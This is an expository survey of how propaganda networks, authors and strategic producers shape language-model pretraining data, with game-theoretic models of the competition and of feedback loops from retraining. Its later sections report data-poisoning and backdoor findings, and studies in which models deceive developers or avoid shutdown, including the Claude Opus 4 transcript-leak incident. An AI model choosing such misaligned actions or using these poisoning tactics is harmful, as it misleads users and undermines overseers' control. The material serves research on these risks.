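| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
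| Websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | No |
| Press releases hosted on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word in one case |

The RT article and the press release show that propaganda can pass through a developer's filters into a model's weights. The press release advertised a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War. The model also recalled phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge.

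The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as evidence that archiving a text does not guarantee that a model will train on it, and Meta's filters may have removed the pages. But the test detects only text that a model can reproduce, and a model is much more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training data. Ten thousand different pages, each appearing once, could affect a model's answers about a subject even if it could not reproduce a passage from any of them. Glassbridge's failure is easier to explain because its article text never reached the archive.

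Pravda's claims may also reach models indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, found Wikipedia pages citing the network's sites and raised the possibility that models could pick up its claims from those pages. Blocking Pravda's own addresses would not prevent this. DFRLab expects the archived articles to skew future models. That is plausible for stories that few others cover, but nobody has yet shown it for Pravda.

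### Authors who write for models

Some authors say openly that they want models to learn from them. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* quotes a column in which Tyler Cowen gives his reasons. He wants to increase his influence and teach models about things he cares about, and he points out that anyone who posts in public is already writing for models. He also thinks that writing for models offers a kind of intellectual immortality, because future systems could recreate an author who had left a detailed record of thoughts and feelings.

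In The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books. He reasons that people will increasingly rely on models to find and explain things, so a book that models haven't been trained on will have little influence. He also expects authors to structure their writing clearly and explicitly so that models can learn from it more easily.

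The evidence supports Cowen's point that public writing already reaches models, and gives some support to his hope that a model can learn an author's voice. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that when he asks models to imitate him, they reproduce the quirks he most dislikes. But a model that can imitate an essayist has not necessarily adopted the essayist's opinions, and no experiment has tested whether one author's essays change a model's answers to prompts that don't mention the author.

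State media is a poor guide to how much an individual author can influence models. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of one kind of content, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. An essayist writing in English about a popular subject has at most one of these advantages, consistent wording.

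Kelly's advice about structure fits the finding that rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia modestly raises the scores that quality filters give it. The American Scholar reports that public relations experts also recommend clear structure and plenty of headings, though much of their advice is about getting chatbots to cite a page, not about training. The companies behind the Glassbridge press releases have in effect paid to get into models, although they paid for distribution and not for training.

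Alexander's objection about post-training extends beyond the sensitive subjects that developers address directly. He suggests, for example, that training models to be helpful also pushes them towards Buddhism. The evidence that post-training outweighs the corpus is mixed, and the poisoning experiments with promoted companies and products gave conflicting results. When Waight and colleagues translated the Llama experiment's post-training instructions into Chinese, the effect of scripted news weakened but did not disappear. The instructions were for general tasks, so even post-training that isn't about politics may partly offset what a model learned from the corpus.

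Commercial models are a harder test of Alexander's argument, because politics is a sensitive subject and their developers post-train them extensively. They still gave more favourable answers about China when prompted in Chinese. If that gap comes from the corpus, post-training has not removed it, perhaps because developers didn't try to. The choice of developer can matter more than the language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the researchers' prompts. The two models differ in both corpus and post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

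Writers also disagree about how long an author's influence lasts. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose arguments influenced Cowen, thinks text in early training data could matter most because later systems will learn partly from what earlier ones produce. Kelly also expects early influence to compound, because he thinks models will probably retain what they learn today. The American Scholar raises the possibility that more capable models will rely less on human text and early influence will fade.

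Kelly treats AI as one system that keeps learning. But a new model pretrained from scratch doesn't inherit the old model's weights. A book influences the new model only if the book is in the new corpus or its ideas appear in other text there, including text that earlier models wrote.

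## Competition among producers and its equilibria

The two hearing-aid makers in the earlier table could publish either one page or a batch. Real producers also choose how much to publish, and the best amount depends on what they expect their rivals to do and how much others have already written. Economists have a standard model for this kind of competition.

### A contest for a share of the text

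Suppose that n producers write about one subject, and that each producer's influence on what a future model learns about it equals its share of the text. Complete control of the subject is worth V. Each document costs c, and producer i publishes xᵢ of them. Its payoff is

V · xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ) − c · xᵢ.

This is a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) gives the example of Bitcoin miners, who pay for computing power and win the next reward with probability proportional to the power they buy. The application to pretraining is an illustration from standard theory, not a finding about any real corpus.

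Let S be the number of documents that everyone else publishes. One more document raises a producer's payoff by about V·S/(x + S)² and costs c, so the producer keeps publishing until the two are equal. Its best response is therefore

x = √(V·S/c) − S,

or nothing at all if S is V/c or more. If all n producers publish the same amount, S is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives the equilibrium:

x = V(n − 1)/(cn²).

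Together they spend V(n − 1)/n. The table uses V = 100 and c = 1.

| Producers | Documents from each | Total spending | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each producer's equilibrium share is the same as it would be if everyone published a single document. Two rivals therefore together spend half of what the subject is worth on offsetting each other's documents, and ten rivals spend 90%.

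When two producers have different costs, the best-response formula implies that their shares of the text are inversely proportional to those costs. If one pays 1 per document and the other pays 4, they publish 16 and 4 documents. Both spend 16, but the producer with the lower cost gets 80% of the influence. At the invented prices used earlier for web comments, automated posting cost about 33 cents per included document and handwritten comments cost about $50, so someone who wrote by hand against an automated rival would end up with less than 1% of the text.

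### How much honest text keeps producers out

Let H be the number of documents on the subject by people who don't care what models learn, and suppose H stays fixed whatever the strategic producers do. S then includes H. A producer with no strategic rivals publishes √(V·H/c) − H documents if H is below V/c. Otherwise it publishes none, because its first document would cost c and add only about V/H to its payoff.

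With V = 100, c = 1 and H = 20, the best volume is √2000 − 20, or about 24.7 documents. That gives the producer about 55% of the text and a net gain of about 30.6. In general, its share is 1 − √(cH/V).

| Honest documents | Documents the producer adds | Its share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 24.7 | 55% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 20.7 | 29% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 11% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

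The producer adds about nine documents both when it dominates the subject and when it has little influence on it. A developer therefore can't judge a campaign's influence just from the amount of text it places.

The honest share of the text falls as more producers enter. With 20 honest documents, it is 45% against one producer, 31% against two and 22% against ten. It can't fall below cH/V, which is 20% here, because nobody gains by adding a document once the total number of documents reaches V/c.

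In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) prove a similar condition for platforms that divide a fixed pot of money among creators in proportion to the quality of their work. A creator joins only if the first bit of quality costs less per unit than 1 divided by the total quality that others supply. In their example, two creators each supply half a unit, so the limit is 1, and a third creator, whose costs start at 4 per unit, stays out. The mathematics is nearly the same as for the web producers, although these creators choose how good to make one item and the web producers choose how many documents to publish.

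The condition depends on how H compares with V/c, so even a large amount of honest text doesn't protect a sufficiently valuable subject. At 33 cents per included document, 10,000 honest documents deter a producer only if control of the subject is worth less than about $3,300. Data voids are cheap to fill, but a famous product category can also be worth entering.

Filtering does not change the outcome of the contest if it removes the same proportion of honest and strategic text. Suppose a filter keeps one document in ten. Each included document then costs the producer ten times as much, but the filter has removed nine tenths of the competing text. The producer publishes the same amount and ends up with the same share. The filters used for Dolma 3 did slightly better, keeping 5.5% of the pages with placed comments and 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. If those rates applied to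 the whole subject, they would have the same effect as raising H from 20 to about 26, and the producer's share would fall from 55% to 49%.

### Whether influence follows the share of text

The contest assumes that every document counts equally, that producers know V, c and H, and that influence is proportional to volume. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, provides a test of the last assumption. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, with half of the solutions correct and half wrong. In one version, all the wrong solutions followed a single consistent false rule. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters then gave the correct solution between 49% and 51% of the two solutions' combined probability. In most of his experiments, training did not favor correct answers when the false ones were consistent. It did favor them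 over one differently constructed false rule, and he could not fully explain why.

Wrong answers that varied at random received less probability than their share of the training text. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four random errors for every correct solution gave the correct one 36% of the probability, although it made up 20% of the text. Producers who contradict one another may therefore have less influence than their combined share of the text, while a company that repeats one claim gets its full share.

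*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes a similar test with facts. After being fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and three other models were just as evenly split. Both experiments support the assumption when the two sides have equal amounts of text, but neither involved full-scale pretraining on web pages.

Results are harder to interpret when the competing sides supply unequal amounts of text. When Krestnikov's consistent false rule supplied 60% of the text, his model assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80% of the text, it did so in 90% of pairs. These figures don't measure how much more probable the false answer was. They still matter to a producer because an assistant that always gives its most probable answer will give that answer every time, even if it is only slightly more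 probable than the alternative.

Economists represent steeper competition by raising each producer's volume to a power τ before calculating the shares. The contest above has τ = 1. With two identical producers, total spending is τV/2, so at τ = 2 they together spend as much as the subject is worth. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that for any τ of 2 or more, competition uses up the whole prize regardless of the number of contestants. Small volumes can have less effect than the model implies, since 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor but 100 were not.

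### Specialising to avoid rivals

Producers may have no stable choice when a platform shows each user only the item that suits them best. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models this case, representing users and items as vectors (lists of numbers). The direction of an item's vector is its genre, and the length is its quality. A producer earns 1 for each user it wins and pays the item's quality raised to a power β.

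No pure equilibrium exists in this game. If two producers tie for a user, either one can win that user outright by making its item very slightly better. There is always an equilibrium in which producers choose at random, and the interesting question is whether they choose among several genres or only compete on quality within one. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes differ by an angle θ, producers specialise when

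β > 2/(1 − cos θ).

If the groups have nothing in common, θ is 90° and the threshold is 2. At 60° it is 4, because one item can more easily please both groups. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of producers. Without specialisation, competition reduces producers' profits to zero. With two producers and two users who have nothing in common, each producer wins one user on average and pays 2/β. If β is 4, each producer keeps half of what it earns.

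Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, assume that producers also care how much users engage with what they see. Under their assumptions, each producer concentrates on a single content feature at equilibrium. If each user cares about only one feature and the platform shows items in proportion to how well they match the user, producers divide themselves among features roughly as the users do. For example, if 60 users care about one feature and 40 care about another, ten producers would split six to four.

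These results apply to pretraining only if questions can stand in for users and the best document on each question determines the model's answer. Training doesn't work that way, because many documents adjust the same weights. The contest gives producers a different reason to specialise. A narrow subject has less honest text, so it takes less effort to enter, even if no rival has competed for the broad one.

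Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, consider producers who compete with an AI system for readers. Each producer can include only a limited amount of information, divided between facts that everyone values and details for a particular audience. Once the AI becomes reliable enough to attract readers, it draws away those whom the producer suited least. The producer then has less reason to appeal broadly and gives more space to details for its remaining audience.

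In an extension of the model, the AI's reliability depends on what producers publish. Producers then cut back on broadly useful information partly to weaken the AI, and may do so before any reader has left. This extension is closer to the pretraining game because producers' writing affects the system they compete with. However, the argument carries over only if a single producer's choices noticeably affect the AI. That is more plausible for a large publisher or a site that dominates a specialised subject than for an ordinary blog.

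### Colonel Blotto and the added documents

A producer with several subjects to cover also has to divide its effort among them. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz model publishers who each divide one document among several topics, and they point out that this game is a version of Colonel Blotto. In Colonel Blotto, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921, commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.

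Suppose two publishers compete over four topics. Each splits its document evenly between two topics that the other ignores, so each wins two. Because its own topics are unopposed, either publisher could cut them to a tenth of the document each, put the remaining eight tenths into one of its rival's topics, and win three. The rival would then have a reason to rewrite too, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

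Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz show that the platform can stop this by adding a few fixed documents. Suppose it adds two documents that together cover four topics, with 26% of a document devoted to each. A publisher now needs at least 26% on a topic to rank first. To keep its own two topics and take one from its rival, it would need 26% + 26% + more than 50%, which is more than a whole document. Even matching its rival at 50% would require 102%. Both publishers therefore leave their documents unchanged.

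The platform never needs to add more documents than there are publishers, however many topics there are. If it sets the same minimum for every topic, best responses also lead to an equilibrium under certain conditions, including that publishers break ties by choosing the option that least harms others. Setting different minimums can reduce the number of documents the platform needs to add, for example from three to one with four publishers and five topics. But the publishers may then keep rewriting in a cycle even though an equilibrium exists, and the equilibrium may cover some topics less well.

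A developer could add reliable documents on thinly covered subjects, but it could not expect so few to have the same effect as in the Blotto game. There, a few documents are enough because a page that falls just short of the minimum wins nothing. In the share contest, an added document only dilutes the others. In the example with V = 100, c = 1 and H = 20, the developer would need 80 more honest documents to keep the producer out. Adding 30 would cut the producer's share from 55% to 29%. The number needed depends on what the subject is worth, not on how many publishers there are. The content of the added documents would also matter, because a model trained on them would learn what they say. In the Blotto game, they never rank first at the equilibrium, so users needn't see them.

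### Whether the rewriting ever stops

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if producers can reach it. Better-response dynamics is a simple account of how they might. One producer at a time switches to any action that improves its payoff, and the process ends when no producer can improve its payoff by switching. If producers always switch to the best action available, the process is called best-response dynamics.

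In some games, the process must end. A potential game has a single function φ of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. In the earlier example of two hearing-aid makers, switching from one page to a batch of reworded pages always gained a maker 1 unit, so the number of makers publishing batches is a potential function. Each improvement raises φ, so players can never return to where they started. If φ has a highest possible value and players ignore gains below some small amount, they must eventually stop.

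Dekel and colleagues modeled publishers that rewrite their documents at a cost to win citations, and examined three ways an AI search engine might distribute credit among them.

- **Winner takes all** gives all the credit to the document closest to the answer. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium.
- **Softmax** gives every document some credit, with the amount rising exponentially as a document gets closer to the answer. It does not produce a potential game, and if it favours the closest documents strongly enough, publishers can go on making profitable changes forever.
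- **The linear rule** starts from equal shares and adjusts each one in proportion to how much closer the document is than the others are on average. This is a potential game if the answer uses every publisher's document, so rewriting must stop. If the answer uses only the closest few, the guarantee fails.

In simulations with five publishers, rewriting almost never settled under winner takes all. Under softmax, it settled in every run in which the answer drew on all five documents, although this was not guaranteed. Acharya and colleagues also found that games without a potential function often settle. In experiments with film ratings, they ran best responses 360 times under each rule. When softmax could show a user any producer's item, every run reached an equilibrium at four of the five settings, and 342 runs did at the fifth. When softmax chose among only the 10 or 20 best matches, between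 147 and 326 runs reached one, depending on the setting. When each user saw only the best match, 269 of the 360 runs reached one.

A platform that chose its rule only for stability could give users worse answers. In the simulations by Dekel and colleagues, winner takes all generally produced answers more relevant to the question and citations more relevant to the answer. But when answers relied only on the publishers' documents and not on the platform's own knowledge, they were less relevant under winner takes all than under the other two rules. Publishers did worse under winner takes all because they had to change their documents more to win credit.

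Pretraining resembles the case where the answer uses every document, because any document that enters the corpus can affect the weights. But a filter that keeps only the top-scoring pages brings back the sudden cut-off that breaks the guarantee. More fundamentally, training doesn't assign credit to publishers. The linear result would apply only if a producer's influence on the model followed the same formula, and nobody has shown that it does.

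The share contest isn't a potential game in this exact sense either, as *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) notes. Ghosh and Goldberg nevertheless prove that identical players approach the equilibrium quickly if they take turns. Suppose V = 100 and c = 1, and one of two producers starts with 4 documents. The other's best response is 16, the first then moves to 24, and the second replies with 24.99, close to the equilibrium of 25.

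With unequal costs, the process may never settle. Suppose one producer pays 1 per document and the other pays 10. If the high-cost producer starts with 1 document, the low-cost producer responds with 9. The high-cost producer then cuts back to about 0.5, and the low-cost producer drops to 6.5. The high-cost producer increases to 1.6, the low-cost producer raises its volume to 10.9, and the high-cost producer stops publishing. The low-cost producer can then dominate the subject with a minimal page, but cutting back that far gives its rival a reason to return.

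Adding a single honest document ends this cycle. The cheap producer then settles on 9 documents, which brings the total to 10, and the expensive producer can't gain by adding any. As in the Blotto game, a small amount of fixed text can stabilise the competition, but here the cheap producer ends up with 90% of the documents on the subject.

### Competing without seeing the score

These dynamics all assume that producers can see how they are doing. Producers of pretraining text have no ranking to check and get no feedback until a developer releases a new model. Dekel and colleagues let each simulation run for up to 1,000 moves. If producers made one move per new model and a new model came out every four months, 1,000 moves would take more than 300 years.

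The long wait between models also lets many producers change their plans at the same time instead of taking turns, and the proofs of convergence don't cover simultaneous moves. Suppose ten producers each have V = 100 and c = 1 on a subject with 20 honest documents, and each expects the others to do what they did last time. If nobody published anything for the last model, each now publishes 24.7 documents, for a total of 247. When they plan for the next model, each sees more than 100 documents from others and stops. If the old pages disappeared, all ten would publish again for the model after that, although there is an equilibrium at about 7.2 documents each.

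Real pages tend to stay online or in archives, so a single flood of text could remain in the training data for years after its producers stop adding to it. Producers who anticipated their rivals' reactions, or expanded gradually, would overshoot less. Even so, when a subject becomes valuable, a developer could see a burst of strategic text far larger than the equilibrium amount.

A producer without serious rivals needs much less feedback. It can count competing pages in a public archive such as Common Crawl, although it has to guess how many will pass a developer's private filters. A moderate error in that guess reduces its gain only slightly. In the example with 20 honest documents, a producer who thinks there are only 5 publishes 17.4 documents instead of 24.7. It gets 46% of the text, and its net gain falls from 30.6 to 29.1. If it thinks there are 50, it publishes 20.7 and gains 30.2.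 If it thinks there are 100 or more, it publishes nothing and loses the whole gain.

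## Repeated training on text that earlier models have changed

Some of the text that other people write changes whenever a developer releases a model, although it was treated as fixed in the contest among producers. Even people with no wish to influence a model repeat what a chatbot told them, publish text that it drafted, or write about the chatbot itself, and the next model trains on the result.

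### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard theory of such loops, with credit scores and traffic forecasts in mind rather than language models. Besides D(θ), the distribution of data that a model with parameters θ brings about, the theory uses a loss function ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly that model predicts an example z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

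PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would itself produce.

Suppose that people who had never consulted a model would, on average, rate a certain hearing aid 1 point above neutral. Reviewers do consult the current model, and every point in its rating adds half a point to theirs. The developer trains the next model on the new reviews, and it learns their average. If θ(t) is the rating in model number t, then

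θ(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·θ(t).

A neutral first model rates the hearing aid at 0. The next three models rate it at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the ratings approach 2, twice the original signal. A rating of 2 is stable because the reviews that follow it average 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The table shows what happens if reviewers respond more strongly, or in the opposite direction.

| Response to each point in the model's rating | Ratings in successive models | Outcome |
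|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Approaches 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | Approaches 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Never settles |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Never settles |

At a response of exactly 1, no stable model exists. At 1.5, a model with a rating of −2 is stable, but retraining does not lead to it, because each new model's rating is 1.5 times as far from −2 as the previous model's.

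In these examples, any stable model is also optimal, because the response changes the average of the reviews but not how much they vary. Stable and optimal models can differ when a model also makes people more predictable. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts whether the next review of a hearing aid will be favourable. For the well-made half of the hearing aids, it predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For the badly made half, it predicts 0.5 − θ, and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ.

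| Model | θ | Prediction for a well-made hearing aid | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model gets the probabilities right, while the optimal model exaggerates them. The exaggeration adds some error but also makes reviewers agree more, and uniform reviews are easier to predict. A developer that only retrains ends up with the stable model, but one that searched for the lowest performative risk would have a reason to push opinions about good and bad products further apart.

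Finding an optimal model is also much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining once on the data that followed its release, but to check whether it is optimal, the developer would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Their condition involves three constants.

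- **ε**, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model does. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, turning one model's data into the other's means moving the examples by at most εd on average.
- **β**, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. Moving the parameters or the example by a distance d changes the slope by at most βd.
- **γ**, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards. At a distance d from the best parameters, the slope is at least γd.

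If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error (z − θ)², both β and γ are 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example with a response of 0.5, the distance from the stable rating halves with each round.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, with the models G(θ) and G(θ′) produced by retraining on the data each one generates. The two sets of data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any point therefore differs between them by at most εβ times that distance. At G(θ′), the slope is zero on the data from θ′, so on the data from θ it is at most εβ times the distance. Strong convexity makes the slope on the data from θ grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum,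 G(θ). So G(θ) and G(θ′) are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as θ and θ′. If that factor is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and they all approach the same point.

Retraining can fail to reach a stable model if any of the conditions isn't met. Suppose a hearing-aid maker floods the web with praise whenever the current model rates its product below 0.5, and publishes nothing otherwise. The next model learns to rate the product 1 after a flood of praise and 0 after none, so successive models alternate between 1 and 0. No stable model exists, because a tiny change in the rating around 0.5 changes the data completely. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with a loss that has no curvature, in which retraining alternates forever even though the data hardly respond to the model.

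### Producers inside the distribution map

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. Each example from D(θ) is the producer's best response to classifier θ, starting from a page on the original web and keeping that page's label. The classifier with the lowest performative risk is the developer's best choice in the one-round filter game. A developer that only retrains on what producers submit, without anticipating how they will adapt, arrives at a stable classifier instead.

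If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in an example, the parameters of stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures how strongly the producers respond to changes in the model. When that response is weak, retraining alone therefore leads to a model close to the one a developer with perfect foresight would choose.

People respond more strongly to a model when adapting to it is easier. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, an applicant who changes a feature by d incurs a penalty of d²/(2ε), and the best response is to shift that feature by ε times the classifier's weight on it. If the penalty for a given change fell to a tenth, the data would be ten times as sensitive to the classifier. By the same reasoning, if language models make rewriting easy, a filter that used to settle after a few rounds of retraining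 might never settle.

### Why the theorem does not cover language models

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so it can have many low points, and retraining on almost the same text can produce very different weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the framework so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This suits language models better, because people respond to a model's answers, and two networks with very different weights can give the same answers.

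The original framework also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that the data respond to each model as if nobody had deployed one before. But web text accumulates. Suppose that every release in the hearing-aid example adds the same number of reviews and the developer trains on all of them, old and new. With a response of 0.5, the ratings still approach 2, but the tenth model's rating is only 1.65, compared with 1.998 if the developer had used only the newest reviews each time. Old text can also stabilize a loop. With a response of −1, the ratings now fall from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. With a response of 1 or more, they still grow without limit, though more slowly.

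Several developers also train on the same web. Suppose that two companies' models each add 0.6 times their own rating to what reviewers write. The combined effect is 1.2, so the ratings grow without limit if both companies keep retraining. A developer that measured only its own model's effect would wrongly expect the ratings to settle.

A more general result requires many releases. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo proved earlier that year that "no-regret" learning methods lead to a randomised form of stability no matter how the data respond. The average loss of these methods ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer uses such a method, choosing at random among all the models deployed so far is approximately stable. Getting closer to stability requires more deployments, which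 is practical for a system that updates every hour but not for one that a company retrains a few times a year.

### Which signals retraining favours

Much of what people write about a product in a world full of chatbots may reflect what chatbots already told them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can recover the part that doesn't come from the model, even when that part is small. In the simplest version, the average outcome for an item is s + r·θ, where s is the stable signal, which would be there without any model, and r is the response. The developer adds a penalty of δ·θ² to the loss, which discourages extreme predictions. Retraining then gives

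θ(t+1) = (s + r·θ(t)) / (1 + δ).

This converges to s/(1 + δ − r) whenever r is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore make it converge however strong the response is. The predictions are all wrong by the same factor, so the order of the items is still right.

Suppose the stable signal is 3 for one hearing aid and 1 for its rival, the response is 1.5, and δ is 1. Without the penalty, the ratings would never settle, but with it, they approach 6 and 2. Even if the first model's ratings are 0 for the better hearing aid and 10 for its rival, the better one is ahead after five rounds.

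That result depends on the response being the same for both products. If people repeat the model's opinion of the rival but ignore its opinion of the better product, the response is 1.5 for the rival and 0 for the better product. The ratings then approach 2 for the rival and 1.5 for the better product. The rival's maker could cause this by republishing everything favourable that a chatbot writes about the rival.

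The stable signal also need not be true. Hardt's example of a stable signal is a video's quality, as opposed to the extra viewing time it gets because a platform promotes it. But anything people would write regardless of the model also counts, including a propaganda network's daily output. Retraining therefore removes the influence of earlier models but not that of steady campaigns by producers. The mathematics also assumes that the developer finds the best possible prediction for every item, which no language model achieves.

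A developer also sees only some of the people who respond to its model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the test makes the model look more accurate than it is. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German employment records, where officials could use predictions to choose who gets job training. These limits become looser as predictions move more people into training. The paper describes this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

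A web crawl also samples only people who publish. Those who publish after consulting a chatbot may repeat its views more than people who publish nothing. If so, a developer that checks a new model against recent web text could conclude that the model matches public opinion well when it mostly matches what the previous model wrote.

### Training on generated text

The best-known worry about these loops is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated text get steadily worse. Hardt traces it to 2024 papers by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues. Part of the problem is that rare material gets lost. If one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's output. Later studies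 found that adding fresh human text, or keeping the old text, could stabilise the loop.

Hardt calculates how quickly fresh text corrects a model. Suppose a share λ of each new corpus comes from the latest model and the rest from a stable source, such as people who write without a model's help. Each round then multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and the source's by λ. If the model generates 90% of the text, 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. If it generates all of the text, the gap stays the same. The gap doesn't grow because the analysis assumes unlimited data, which leaves out the accidental loss of rare material.

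Developers that keep all their old text correct errors much more slowly. If fresh text makes up a fixed share f of the text they add each round, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−f). If half of the added text is fresh, the total number of rounds must quadruple to halve the gap. If a tenth is fresh, the total must grow about 1,000-fold. This supports a limited version of Gwern's view that early text could matter most, since an early corpus loses influence very slowly if nobody discards it.

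However, people post the generated answers and pictures they like, not a random sample. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on such selections. Suppose a chatbot gives two kinds of answer, A and B, equally often. Users see two answers at a time, post one, and choose A over B 60% of the time. If each new model trains only on the posts from the previous round, A's share rises to 55% after one round, 60% after two and 89% after ten. If half of every corpus is instead a fixed collection in which A and B are equally common, A's share settles at about 55%.

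In Wei and colleagues' model, users' tastes also drift towards whatever the chatbot produces. They prove that without outside text, any kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead, and users' tastes then settle on it too. With enough outside text in every round, the loop always settles at the same point, wherever it starts. They tested the theory on image generators and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

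Producers can also influence the corpus by choosing which model outputs to publish. A hearing-aid maker could ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and publish only the flattering answers. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial selection systematically misaligned a model, and other work in which even well-meant selection backfired when several models trained on each other's output. The outside text protects a model only if strategic producers haven't shaped it too.

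### Text about AI

Researchers can study the loop directly in stories, news and research about AI. People write about how models behave, and later models train on that writing. If models learn from it how an AI is expected to behave, frequent descriptions of dangerous AI could make later models more dangerous.

Anthropic documented one complete cycle of this loop in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025). The company had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which a model believed that its training would teach it to disregard animal welfare. The transcripts entered Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. An early version of the model then sometimes behaved as if the setting were real, and referred to a chicken company invented for the experiment. Anthropic trained against this behaviour and largely removed it. Small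 follow-up tests suggested that the transcripts had not changed the model's behaviour more broadly. The company now adds marker strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training data.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the main controlled experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text. For another, they removed text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two used ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's generated documents and well in the other's.

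The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. The generated documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the scenarios, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

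| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects these answers. The second row comes closest to measuring the natural loop, because it shows what happens without the discussion of AI that people publish. But the blocklist removed favourable and neutral text as well as alarming stories, so the comparison doesn't show that the alarming stories were responsible. Adding more stories about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on scenarios without matching documents. Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion.

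The difference shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training corrects behaviour more easily when a model has seen it before. But the effect of bad examples lasted in some versions where the team added them only near the end of training.

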